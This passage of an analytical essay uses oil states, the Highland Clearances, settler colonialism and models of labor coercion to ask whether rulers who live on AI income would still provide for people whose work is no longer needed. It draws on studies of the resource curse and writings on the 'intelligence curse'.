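After production took off, GDP per person was about 36 percent higher than the comparison implied it would otherwise have been. Outside the rich countries of the OECD, people had 0.89 more years of schooling on average, and about 11 fewer infants died per 1,000 births. The schooling result is more convincing because infant mortality had already started to fall, compared with other countries, before the oil began to flow, while schooling had not started to rise. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013), a study of 150 countries, also found that oil reduced infant mortality.

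In the ten of Smith's countries with usable data, the non-oil economy was about 17 percent smaller than it would have been without oil. Selling oil abroad pushes up a country's exchange rate, which makes it harder for its factories and farms to export. People who did not share in the oil money may therefore have lost some of their own income.

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, calls Nigeria perhaps the most dramatic example of the resource curse. Oil revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, yet income per person stayed at about $1,100, among the lowest in the world. In Smith's analysis, however, Nigeria did significantly better than similar African countries that found no oil. Both can be right, because many countries in the region did even worse than Nigeria.

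### Compared with what?

The studies disagree largely because most of those that find harm hold GDP per person constant. In effect, they compare an oil state with an equally rich country that has no oil. But oil is a large part of why the oil state is rich, so a much poorer country would be a more natural comparison. Eibl and Hertog argue that holding GDP constant makes oil states look worse than they are. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the researcher has held constant something that the treatment (here, oil) changed.

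Two invented countries make this easier to see. Petria and Agraria start out identical in 1960. Petria then strikes oil.

| | Income per person, 1960 | Income per person, 2000 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1960 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petria (oil) | $2,000 | $16,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Agraria (no oil) | $2,000 | $4,000 | 200 | 80 |

Petria has 30 fewer child deaths per 1,000 births than Agraria. If Petria would have had Agraria's death rate without oil, then oil prevented those deaths.

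Now suppose that among countries without oil, each doubling of income goes with 25 fewer deaths. Petria's income is two doublings above Agraria's, so a researcher who holds income constant expects 80 − 50 = 30 deaths. Petria has 50, and the researcher reports that oil costs 20 lives per 1,000 births. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake, and the two answers fit together:

total effect of oil (−30) = usual effect of the extra income (−50) + shortfall (+20)

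Petria's extra income lowered child mortality, but only 60 percent as much as the same increase usually does. Its government does not spend the money as well as other governments usually do.

Some of the shortfall would probably appear even under rulers who cared about their people. Oil can make a country rich in ten years, but training doctors takes decades, as does replacing an older generation with a better-educated one. Countries that became rich without oil often did so because they already had good schools and courts, which also help children survive. Part of an oil state's GDP also goes to foreign companies and never reaches the government. The 20 deaths in this example are therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm done by neglect than to an estimate of it.

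Not all of the bad results come from holding income constant. Caselli and Michaels compared Brazilian towns that had been alike before the oil, and still found that little of the money reached people. Perhaps national governments spend oil money better than town governments do, or oil helps people in ways outside the government's budget. Smith's method would count the benefits of a new road to an oil port and the wages of the people who built it, while Caselli and Michaels designed their study to exclude such effects.

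### Which comparison fits an AI economy

The comparison with Agraria is the better starting point for judging whether people would be better off than if nobody had built the AI. The comparison with equally rich countries shows how much people lose because the wealth does not depend on them, which matters for forecasts that begin with the size of the economy. Suppose someone predicts that AI will quadruple a country's income, then estimates its future living standards from countries that are four times as rich today. Those countries needed their workers, so the forecast is probably too optimistic. If AI income worked like Petria's oil income, people would get only about 60 percent of the expected improvement. The 60 percent is invented, and none of the studies above gives a reliable figure to replace it.

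The comparison with Agraria is also a flawed guide to AI, because oil adds to people's income while taking away only some of their earnings from work, and AI might take away nearly all of them. Suppose Petrians still earn $4,000 each from work, and oil brings in another $12,000 per person, of which the government passes on a quarter. They live on $7,000, compared with $4,000 in Agraria. If the $12,000 came from AI instead, and AI had also ended their earnings, they would live on $3,000, less than the Agrarians, even though the government passed on the same share.

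Growth could make up for this. At the same rate of sharing, Petrians would catch up with Agraria once AI income reached $16,000 per person. If only a tenth of that income reached them, about what the poorest households gained in the Brazilian towns, it would take $40,000 per person, nearly three times today's world output per person. That is a small increase next to the hundredfold growth in the argument from abundance. But catching up this way assumes that rulers who no longer need people at all would still pass on a tenth. We can't learn from oil states whether they would, because rulers there have never stopped needing people altogether.

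### How people misuse the evidence

Writers on AI sometimes treat the resource curse as if it made poverty certain. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, and concludes that states funded by AI would lose their incentive to look after people.

Most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia are not destitute, though some residents are poor and citizens have little say in how they are governed. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. That could hardly have happened if most families were destitute. Saudi Arabia's rate is also below 10, and the World Bank classes both as high-income countries. Venezuela is a better example of mass destitution, though its worst poverty came after its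 oil income had collapsed. Equatorial Guinea fits the description. According to Eibl and Hertog, the vast majority there live in abject poverty, even though resource income per person has been about the same as Oman's.

Norway has plenty of oil and its people live very well, but it was a stable democracy with strong institutions before it found oil. Norwegian politicians had to win elections whether or not they needed anyone's taxes. The country is good evidence that voters who already control their government can keep control of a windfall, but we can learn very little from it about rulers who do not answer to voters.

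The way researchers measure oil wealth can also create the appearance of a resource curse where none exists. Many early studies divided a country's resource exports by its GDP. Suppose two countries each export $500 worth of oil per person, but one has $1,000 of other output per person and the other has $20,000. Oil exports are 33 percent of GDP in the first and 2.4 percent in the second, so the first looks far more dependent on oil because it is poor. Ross adds that poor countries export a larger share of the oil they pump because they cannot afford to use it. He notes that researchers have been switching to measures such as the value of oil produced per person.

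Slow growth is a poor sign of harm for a related reason. If half of an economy is an oil industry that has stopped growing and the other half grows by 4 percent a year, the whole grows by only 2 percent, even though nothing is wrong with the half where most people work. In *The Resource Curse*, James (2014) attributes the slow growth of resource-rich countries to this effect and finds little evidence that resources held back other industries. That conflicts with Smith's 17 percent figure, which is based on only ten countries.

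Even a sound average can mislead by hiding differences between countries. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, argues that oil money has many effects, some good and some bad, and that the mix depends on each country's history, so looking for one effect that holds everywhere produces contradictory results. Iqbal and Kiendrebeogo (2017), in *Why do some oil-rich countries perform better than others?*, report, for example, that oil states in the Middle East and North Africa, where people had enough to eat, reduced child mortality faster, while hunger held back Angola and the Republic of Congo.

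Smith's own results vary just as much. Smith also compared each country with a weighted average of neighbors without oil, chosen to resemble the country as closely as possible before production began. After production began, infant mortality was lower than in the comparison average in six of the developing countries, higher in three and about the same in two.

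## Why some oil-rich rulers are generous, and whether that carries over to AI

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make the clearest contrast among oil states. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman's child mortality, which fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010, with Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality, which fell from 263 to 109.

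These figures seem to mix two measures. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday and child mortality counts deaths before the fifth, so child mortality is always higher. The figures for Oman are close to the infant rates in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. The figure of 109 for Equatorial Guinea matches the child mortality rate in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*. The table compares the two countries on the same measures, using UNICEF's *Oman* and FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* for the other two figures.

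| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first birthday | 9.5 | 75 |
| Before the fifth birthday | 12 | 109 |

The gap is smaller than the original figures suggest, but young children in Equatorial Guinea were still eight or nine times as likely to die.

Oman also had a head start, but that explains only part of the difference. It first exported oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large fields began producing only in the mid-1990s. In Oman's first 20 years as an exporter, infant mortality fell by 77 percent, from 187 to 42 deaths per 1,000 live births. In Equatorial Guinea it fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 2016, from 115 to 61, even though better vaccines and medicines were available by then.

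### How Oman changed course

Oil money did not make Oman's rulers generous at first. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, feared debt and stalled most of the few schools and clinics he had started. He also thought education led to revolt. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. In 1968 he budgeted 75 percent for defense, 1.3 percent for health and 0.8 percent for education.

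Even so, leftist rebels rose in 1965 in Dhofar, a region in the south. Their main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while oil income grew and people in neighboring states lived better and better. Most of the fighters cared more about hunger and oppression than about Marxism. In 1968 the rebels declared that they wanted to take over all of Oman and its neighbors, and in 1969 a second group began organizing young people in Oman's northern heartland. Britain's consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. When the second group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

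Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971, and by another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had 750 schoolchildren in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. It had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Oil income was growing so fast that Qaboos could pay for both this and a larger army. He still spent 45 percent of the budget on defense and security in 1975, and by 1976 he had beaten the rebels.

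This sequence is good evidence that oil alone wasn't enough, because Said had oil and did little with it. It is harder to tell whether Qaboos acted from fear or from kindness. In 1966 he complained privately that his father ignored what people wanted. But British diplomats recorded that he saw rapid development as important to the stability of his rule, and they had no obvious reason to flatter him in confidential reports. Britain's part in the coup makes Oman unusual. Iran's military help matters less because Iran sent it only in late 1972, after Qaboos had made the main welfare decisions.

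Qaboos seems to have sped up a fall in infant mortality that had already begun, so the change of ruler doesn't account for all the lives saved, either. By FRED's figures, infant mortality fell by 3.7 percent a year in the 1960s, under Said, then by 6.2 percent in the 1970s and 9.6 percent in the 1980s. The early figures are probably rough, because hardly anyone in Oman was recording births and deaths.

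### Why only some threats lead to welfare

Eibl and Hertog build a general explanation on the Omani case. They assume that rulers want first to stay in power and second to keep as much of the oil money as they can. An oil-rich ruler who faces no threat shares the money with a small circle and neglects everyone else. The ruler shares it more widely when an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government and the ruler thinks better living conditions would draw its supporters away.

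Other kinds of trouble don't have this effect. Riots die down by themselves. A ruler can buy off rival generals and cousins one at a time, which costs much less than building hospitals. Separatists want their own country, and a new clinic seldom changes their minds, so governments usually send the army and sometimes withdraw services from the region as punishment.

Rulers without oil may face the same kind of movement and still not respond with welfare, because they have less money. Suppose enough troops cost 5 units of money, and schools and clinics cost another 5. A ruler with an oil income of 40 can buy both and keep 30. A ruler with an income of 8 can afford only one and will probably choose the troops. Oil rulers also prefer welfare to elections, since they can pay for welfare without giving up control.

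Welfare may continue after the movement that prompted it is gone. Taking away a school or a pension gives opponents something to rally around, so it can be safer for rulers to keep paying. Oman's leftists had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the country has universal access to health care and education today, according to UNICEF's *Children in Oman*.

*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that rulers can trigger conflict by giving people a small share of oil wealth, but a large share can prevent it. One possible reason is that a small payment helps people organize without being enough to make peace attractive. Paying people directly prevents conflict best, although people consume the most when the money goes to local governments. Some transfers keep the peace by strengthening a repressive government.

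### Testing the explanation across countries

Eibl and Hertog tested their theory on data from around the world since 1950, because one country's history can't establish a general rule. They used expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of how active movements against the political system were in each country each year. They counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, meaning a substantial threat to the regime. They counted it as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil.

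They then estimated what would have happened without the movement. They identified trends that unthreatened countries shared, such as the worldwide spread of schooling. They measured how closely each threatened country had followed those trends over at least ten earlier years, and projected its path forward. If they projected that 40 percent of a country's teenagers would be in secondary school, and 55 percent were, they attributed the 15-point difference to the movement.

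The average difference in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points over the 15 years after a movement arose to take over the central government. Access to health care and good basic schooling also became more equal, usually after a few years. The results for the other combinations were weaker.

| | Movement wanted to take over the center | Movement wanted to break away |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich countries | More equal health care and education, higher secondary enrollment, unclear effect on primary enrollment | No consistent effect |
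| Other countries | No consistent effect | Worse on every measure except primary enrollment, though less clearly so in other versions of the analysis |

The unclear result for primary schools does little to weaken the overall finding, because many countries were already close to full enrollment and had little room to improve. Using the exact amount of oil income instead of a cutoff gave similar results. The results were also similar without the Middle East and North Africa, which suggests that the whole pattern doesn't come from a handful of Arab monarchies that copied one another. Without that region, though, the effect on equality in education was sometimes too uncertain to count.

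But the pattern holds for leftist movements and not for the few religious and fascist ones, perhaps because only leftists clearly demanded redistribution. It also disappears when mineral income or foreign aid takes the place of oil, though those sums are much smaller. Some groups in the analysis contain very few countries. For example, the estimate for secondary schooling in countries that faced separatists but had no oil is based on six countries.

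Movements also don't arise at random, and people might be more likely to organize in countries where schooling was about to expand anyway, although the threatened countries showed no sign of pulling ahead beforehand. Eibl and Hertog also could not test whether unthreatened oil rulers are stingier than rulers without oil, the half of the theory that matters most for people who can't threaten their rulers.

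In all four groups of countries, physical repression rose after a movement appeared. The kind of protest also seems to matter. In Nimah Mazaheri's study of developing countries since 1990, which Eibl and Hertog cite, those with oil provided more welfare in years of peaceful protest and less in years of violent protest.

### Norway, and who counts as a citizen in the Gulf

Norwegians could already vote their rulers out, so they did not have to frighten them. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, quotes the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who points out that the country also had working courts, little corruption and a press that watched the government closely. By the series' figures, Norway's oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Spending 3 percent of that each year would provide about $9,000 for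 every Norwegian.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway fits that finding, though one country is weak evidence. Critics of the resource curse object that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in far too many ways to attribute the whole gap between them to institutions. Congo is also a weak example because the $24 trillion in minerals that Drago and Laine mention is untapped and so brings in no revenue, and because the country has been through decades of war.

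In the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf, the people whose work the economy needs often have the fewest rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers, drive the trucks and clean the houses, and the economy would suffer badly if most of them left. Yet they cannot vote or expect to become citizens, and they risk deportation if they strike. Citizens who work mostly have government jobs, which often exist mainly to pay them. Citizens also get free schooling and health care and, in some of these countries, land or cheap housing loans.

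Employers in the Gulf need migrant builders, but the builders have little bargaining power because each of them is easy to replace. If 500 of them stop work, the employer can send them home and hire 500 others from Nepal or Bangladesh. Builders could improve their terms only by withholding their labor together, and the government makes that very hard. Being needed therefore does not protect people who cannot organize. Gulf citizens, meanwhile, have not become poor even though their labor isn't needed.

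Kuwait also has around 100,000 stateless residents, called bidoon. Many are descended from families who failed to register when Kuwait first defined who its citizens were. Until the mid-1980s the government gave them many of the same services as citizens. It had plenty of money to go on supporting them, but it reclassified them as illegal residents and withdrew most of these services, even though bidoon still made up much of the lower ranks of the army and police. After Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990–91, it also dismissed most of those soldiers.

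### What best explains the differences

Threats explain the timing of generosity better than anything else. They explain why Oman's spending jumped in 1970 rather than in 1967, when oil money started to arrive. Eibl and Hertog find much the same sequence in the other Gulf monarchies. In Qatar, for example, demonstrators carried pictures of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser through the streets in 1963, and the ruler responded with promises of material improvement and a rapid expansion of services.

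Equatorial Guinea fits as well. Its government has never faced a popular movement that looked able to take over the country. Obiang has survived several plots, but they came from soldiers and foreign mercenaries, and building schools would not have stopped them. When separatists on the island of Bioko attacked army posts in 1998, the government made mass arrests.

A small population makes generosity cheaper. Qatar, for example, has only a few hundred thousand citizens and a very high income per citizen. But population size can't explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea differed, because their resource income per person was about the same and Equatorial Guinea has fewer people (1.9 million to Oman's 5.5 million, by UNICEF's count).

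Kinship doesn't explain rulers' generosity any better. Said and Qaboos were father and son, with the same ties to the same tribes, yet they treated their people differently. Obiang belongs to the Fang, as do most people in Equatorial Guinea, but the money goes to his family and a small circle around them. Many of Kuwait's stateless people come from the same tribes as its citizens but don't get the same benefits. Rulers may well favor their relatives, but that feeling is unlikely to extend to a whole nation.

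Citizenship seems to determine who gets the money once a ruler has decided to spend it. The threat that started Kuwait's welfare state came mostly from citizens, and the law then fixed who would benefit. This makes citizenship valuable, but the rulers decide who has it. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

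The Gulf is therefore both encouraging and worrying for people whose labor AI has made unnecessary. Two generations of citizens have lived well even though the economy needed little of their work. But they got this arrangement when they could still threaten their rulers, and people who weren't counted as citizens got very little, even if they lived nearby.

### Why AI income might be worse than oil

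Drago and Laine think that AI would do more than oil ever has to weaken rulers' reasons for looking after people. AI and robots could replace even the oil workers, officials and soldiers whom rulers of oil-rich states still need. AI also keeps improving, so a job that people still do this year may be gone the next.

They add that oil runs out and AI does not. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries before demand for its oil falls, and it has loosened some restrictions on women in the process. A ruler whose income came from AI would have no such reason to prepare for an economy that depends on people. This point seems weaker than the others, because oil rulers often don't prepare for the oil running out either. Equatorial Guinea's oil output is falling, but *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026* (Diarra, 2026) describes a new capital city under construction.

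Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's argument that fear of revolt led Gulf rulers to build welfare states, but give three reasons not to count on this happening with AI. One is that rulers who pay out of fear still have no other reason to care about people. That is true, but a clinic treats patients whatever the ruler's motive for building it, so the motive matters for estimating living standards only if the fear goes away.

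They also expect such bargains to be unstable, because a regime that has bought people off can always go back to repression. Oman is evidence against this. Its government kept up its schools and clinics for half a century after it defeated the rebels, although some Gulf states have trimmed other benefits. But throughout that time Oman's soldiers and officials were Omanis with families who used the schools, or foreigners who might have gone home, and nobody has tried the same bargain with a machine army.

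Their remaining and most serious reason is that AI would let the state find nearly every threat early, and autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. The movements in Eibl and Hertog's data had a permanent organization that could recruit members and learn from its mistakes. Oman's rebels had five years to grow between their first attacks and the coup. A government that could read every message might arrest the first twenty members in the first month, leaving no movement to buy off.

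AI could also prevent the kind of coup that changed Oman's policy. The rebels never took the capital, but they frightened people close to Said, who removed him with the help of officers and British advisers. If Said had had AI guards that obeyed only him, Qaboos could have done no more than keep complaining in private.

Drones might spread power instead of concentrating it. The Intelligence Curse itself retells an argument about ancient weapons from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large parts of the population, and economic inequality fell. Cheap drones that anyone could build at home would be more like iron, but if drones needed advanced chips and a large AI system to guide them, they would be more like bronze, and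 a government could control who had them.

### What oil states never had

Output could be far larger than any oil state's income, and a richer ruler has more to lose. Suppose that schools, clinics and pensions good enough to keep people content cost $3,000 per person a year, and that a ruler regards losing power as equivalent to losing ten years of income. With $8,000 per person a year from oil, the ruler would lose $80,000 per person. Paying is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of losing power by at least 3.75 percentage points:

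smallest worthwhile reduction in risk = cost of welfare / loss if overthrown = 3,000 / 80,000

With an AI income 100 times as large, the ruler would lose $8 million per person in a revolt, so welfare would be worth paying for if it reduced the chance of revolt by 0.0375 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700. Such a ruler might pay for welfare even if a revolt almost certainly would not happen.

This calculation depends on what people want. If they want a decent life, the cost stays at $3,000. If they want a fair share, the cost grows with the ruler's income, and the reduction in risk has to be 3.75 points however rich the economy becomes. The Dhofar rebels seem to have wanted both, since they were hungry but also angry that others were getting rich from their country's oil. Surveillance could also be a cheaper way for the ruler to become safer. If $100 of surveillance per person lowers the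 risk as much as $3,000 of welfare, a frightened ruler will buy the surveillance first, and there may be too little risk left for the welfare to reduce.

Drago and Laine agree that great wealth could leave people comfortable even without any power. But they argue that greed and competition have no natural limit, and that nobody should trust an arrangement to last if they have no power in it.

Competition among AI producers is another difference from oil, and some critics think it undermines the comparison altogether. An AI system can lose much of its value within months of a rival releasing a stronger one, while an oil field doesn't become worthless because a neighbor finds a better one. The AI system's owner has to keep spending to stay ahead, so they can't easily live on the income as Obiang does. Competition also lowers prices, which passes some of the gains to anyone who can afford to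 buy.

But people with no income can't buy much even at low prices, and a company that reinvests everything leaves little profit to tax. Drago and Laine expect that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could also fall behind rival states that didn't. Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent partly because an oil field can't be moved to another country, but Nayebi warns that AI income probably will be able to move. Nayebi still draws a lesson from oil that a capable state can turn concentrated income into lasting public assets instead of relying on occasional handouts.

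Finally, many of the countries where AI might replace workers are already democracies with large welfare states. Said only had to leave schools unbuilt, but a government in France or Japan would have to close schools that people use and stop pensions they live on, while those people could still vote and strike. Most of the countries that fared badly with oil had no comparable services to lose. If Masi and Ricciuti's result carried over to AI, established democracies would fare reasonably well.

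Pessimists answer that democracy may have depended on rulers needing many workers and soldiers, and that if so, it would not survive for long once rulers stopped needing them. We can't use Norway to test this, because oil supplies only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and the state still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, run hospitals and serve in the army.

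### Which oil state fits which AI scenario

| AI scenario | Closest case | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in a rich democracy tax AI companies before most people lose their jobs | Norway | AI companies can move, and Norway still needs its people's work |
| An autocrat lives on AI income but has human soldiers and an organized opposition | Oman in the 1970s | AI surveillance might break up the opposition early |
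| Machines do the work in a country with few citizens and a very large income | Citizens of Qatar or Kuwait | Citizens there still staff the police and the ministries |
| One country has the AI, and the excluded population lives elsewhere | Kuwait's stateless residents | Foreigners have governments of their own, some with nuclear weapons |
| A small group commands an automated army and faces no threat | Equatorial Guinea | Obiang needs human guards, and has far less to give away |

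The first three scenarios could follow one another in the same country. Its government might begin like Norway's. Once people's work and votes stopped mattering, they could keep what they had already secured for a while, as Oman kept its schools after the rebels were gone. For estimates, the date when the army no longer needs people may therefore matter more than the date when the economy no longer needs them.

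No oil state closely matches the last scenario. Equatorial Guinea is the best guide to what an unthreatened ruler would want to do, but it isn't much use for estimating how much people would get. Suppose a twentieth of its income of $8,000 per person, or $400 a year each, reaches ordinary people. A twentieth of an income 100 times larger would be $40,000, enough to live very well. But some of the $400 would come from the wages of soldiers, clerks and oil workers, who spend their pay in local shops. A ruler who had replaced them all with machines would no longer have to pay those wages.

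## Physical security when people are not needed but their land may be

A ruler who has replaced soldiers and clerks with machines can stop paying those workers, and may also want them gone. Someone with a good income from shares can still lose their home or their life to a government that wants their land. The risk that rulers will kill people, drive them out or leave them to die therefore needs to be estimated separately from income.

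One motive rulers might have for removing people is to take something they hold, such as a valley, a harbor or a mineral deposit. Suppose the people of a district bring their ruler 100 a year in rent and taxes, and the empty land would bring in 80, so the ruler leaves them alone. If AI cuts what the people bring in to 10 and raises the value of the empty land to 300 a year, the ruler gains 290 a year by removing them, before the cost of doing so.

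Rulers also attack people they fear. People whose labor has lost its value are less dangerous because they can't strike or withhold taxes, but they have more reason to revolt, and killing them no longer deprives the ruler of workers.

Finally, rulers may ignore people. If clinics close and food stops coming, people can die without anyone ordering it. Rulers who needed healthy workers and recruits had a selfish reason to prevent this, but that reason disappears once labor is worthless.

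### The Highland Clearances

Between about 1760 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted the people of entire districts. The landlords' ancestors had been clan chiefs, who gave out land in return for military service. In 1746, the British government defeated the last Jacobite rising, a revolt to restore the Stuart kings, and then imposed its rule on the region. After that, chiefs had less use for fighting men and came to see land mainly as a source of income.

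According to the historian Tom Devine (1987), major changes began only about two decades later, when Britain's growing cities were paying more for cattle, wool and other Highland goods. The loss of military value removed a reason to keep people on the land, but landlords evicted them when they found a more profitable use for it.

The land was often used for sheep farming, which needed very few people, usually one shepherd for 600 sheep. The county of Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, which at that ratio would employ roughly 220 shepherds. Sheep could graze the hills in summer, but to survive the winter they needed the low ground where people had their fields. Between about 1810 and 1825, the Sutherland estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people from the interior to the coast.

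Most tenants held their land from year to year without a lease, so a landlord needed only a writ from the local court to evict them. Some resisted, and in 1813 tenants in the Strath of Kildonan held out for more than six weeks and won concessions. A correspondent told the home secretary that year that most local militiamen either faced eviction themselves or sympathized with those who did, so the authorities needed a different kind of force. The historian Richards describes the trial of the Sutherland agent Patrick Sellar for culpable homicide (roughly manslaughter) over his part in the removals. The court acquitted him.

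Landlords treated evicted people differently depending on whether they could still use their labor. Until about 1815, many landlords wanted workers to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an alkali used in soap and glass. This work employed 25,000 to 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands. Landlords gave evicted families plots on the coast, often too small to live on, so that the families would have to take other work. Landlords also backed an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive.

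Then the kelp industry collapsed. The price in Liverpool fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to under £4 in 1828, while the population kept growing. When the potato crop failed in the 1840s, landlords feared they would have to pay for years of relief. Many now offered the tenants they were evicting a ticket to North America or Australia. Devine estimates that about 16,000 people emigrated with help from landlords or charities between 1846 and 1856, about a tenth of the population of the crofting districts in 1841. Cameron (2015), in *The Highland Clearances*, likewise distinguishes a period of resettlement up to 1815 from the evictions that came later.

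Comparing the two periods is useful because landlords could easily evict most tenants in both but had far less use for their labor in the second. Landlords resettled people nearby when their labor was worth something and shipped them overseas when it wasn't. The change had other causes too. The Highlands had been very poor long before the evictions, and by the 1840s there were more people to feed. Many estates had also passed to new owners, and Parliament had repealed the restrictions on emigration.

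The Clearances killed relatively few people directly, and those who left could find work in Glasgow, Canada or Australia. People whose labor AI had made worthless everywhere would not be able to find work by moving. The small tenants, called crofters, gained secure rights to their land in 1886, after most of the evictions had ended. Devine attributes this partly to growing public sympathy. Many crofters had also gained the vote two years earlier.

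### Settler colonies

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonizers who wanted native people's labor from those who wanted their land. A colonizer who lives off people's work has to keep enough of them alive to do it. Settlers who want to farm the land themselves would rather the people weren't there. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe therefore calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal." Settlers can remove a people by killing them, driving them out, or absorbing them into settler society until no separate people is left to claim the land.

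Both kinds of treatment occurred in the American South. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States forced some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws off their land (Wolfe 2013, *The Settler Complex*). Planters then brought in hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people to grow cotton there. The enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although Congress had banned the import of slaves in 1808. Owners kept enslaved people alive because they were worth money, so being needed protected their lives to some extent but gave them no freedom.

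The Indian Removal Act of 1830 entitled the people forced out to land west of the Mississippi, the cost of the journey and support for the first year, but this help was often late or inadequate. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died in the camps, on the way or soon after they arrived. Settlers later wanted the removed nations' new territory as well, and in 1889 the United States began opening much of it to them.

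Wolfe says that settlers usually tried at first to make native people work for them, and in some industries, such as Andean mining and Australian cattle ranching, they continued to do so. But native workers could run away to people who would shelter them, and many died of imported diseases. Settlers also did not want to rely on people they were trying to get rid of. So they brought in slaves, convicts or indentured workers. Whether settlers valued a people's labor also varied by place. Settlers in Fiji brought in workers from South Asia and dismissed the Fijians as unfit for labor, while planters in Queensland put Fijians to work on sugar.

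Settlers stopped needing native people's labor because they could get other workers, and AI would give rulers workers they could take anywhere. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because epidemics caused much of the fall in native populations. The total loss of life is therefore a poor measure of what people will do to get land.

### An AI economy as a colonial power

The Oxford economist Carvalho makes the colonial comparison directly in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He describes a scenario, which he considers possible but unlikely, in which most people end up "left for dead, or worse." A feudal lord could not grow his own food, so he lived among stewards, smiths and butchers and owed them certain things by custom. A rich family with advanced robots might need no one. In one example, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm its land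 and run its household. The family sells nothing, leaving no sales or wages to tax, and rarely meets anyone outside its own circle.

Carvalho thinks the nearest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and local political institutions. This left people unable to live as they had before and poorly prepared for the new economy. Carvalho thinks AI could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. For example, if AI outperforms most programmers, fewer students learn to program. The next generation is less skilled, employers automate more, and children grow up around fewer adults who work.

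This matters for security because people would find it harder to fall back on an economy of their own. Farmers who have lost their land can still farm if they get it back, but their grandchildren may not know how. We can learn less about violence from the comparison. Settlers attacked native people because they wanted what those people had, whereas Carvalho's rich families withdraw to their estates and might leave everyone else alone. If those families wanted more land, the American and Scottish cases would be better guides.

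### When being needed made things worse

In King Leopold II's Congo, from 1885 to 1908, people suffered because their rulers needed their labor. Wild rubber took a great deal of work to collect, so Leopold's agents set quotas for villages, took women hostage until the men brought in enough, and had soldiers kill or mutilate people who resisted. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the number of deaths is very uncertain, but historians often put the loss of population in the millions.

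Serfs and slaves were needed too. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) modeled why employers use force to get workers. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", a term that also covers guards, courts that favor the employer and confiscated identity papers. Someone who refuses to work and escapes gets what they could earn elsewhere minus g, the harm the employer does to them first.

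The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds. The harder the worker tries, the higher the chance of success, a. Each extra unit of threatened harm lets the employer cut the wage by one unit, which saves a units on average. The employer keeps adding guns until the next unit costs as much as it saves. If the cost of guns is ηg²/2, where η measures how expensive coercion is, then

g = a / η

Suppose η is 0.1 and a worker could get 20 elsewhere. If the work succeeds half the time, the employer chooses g = 5, and the worker ends up with the equivalent of 15. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, g is 8 and the worker ends up with 12. People are therefore worse off working for a more productive employer, who gains more by forcing them to work hard. Better opportunities elsewhere reduce coercion because they make people more expensive to employ, so the employer asks for less effort and gains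 less from guns.

The model helps explain why plague had opposite effects in different parts of Europe. A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages coercion, but it can also raise what they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. After the Black Death, serfs in western Europe could escape to cities that were short of workers, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, cities were fewer and weaker, while western buyers wanted the region's grain, and landlords tightened their control. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) notes that the two regions had lost comparable shares of their populations.

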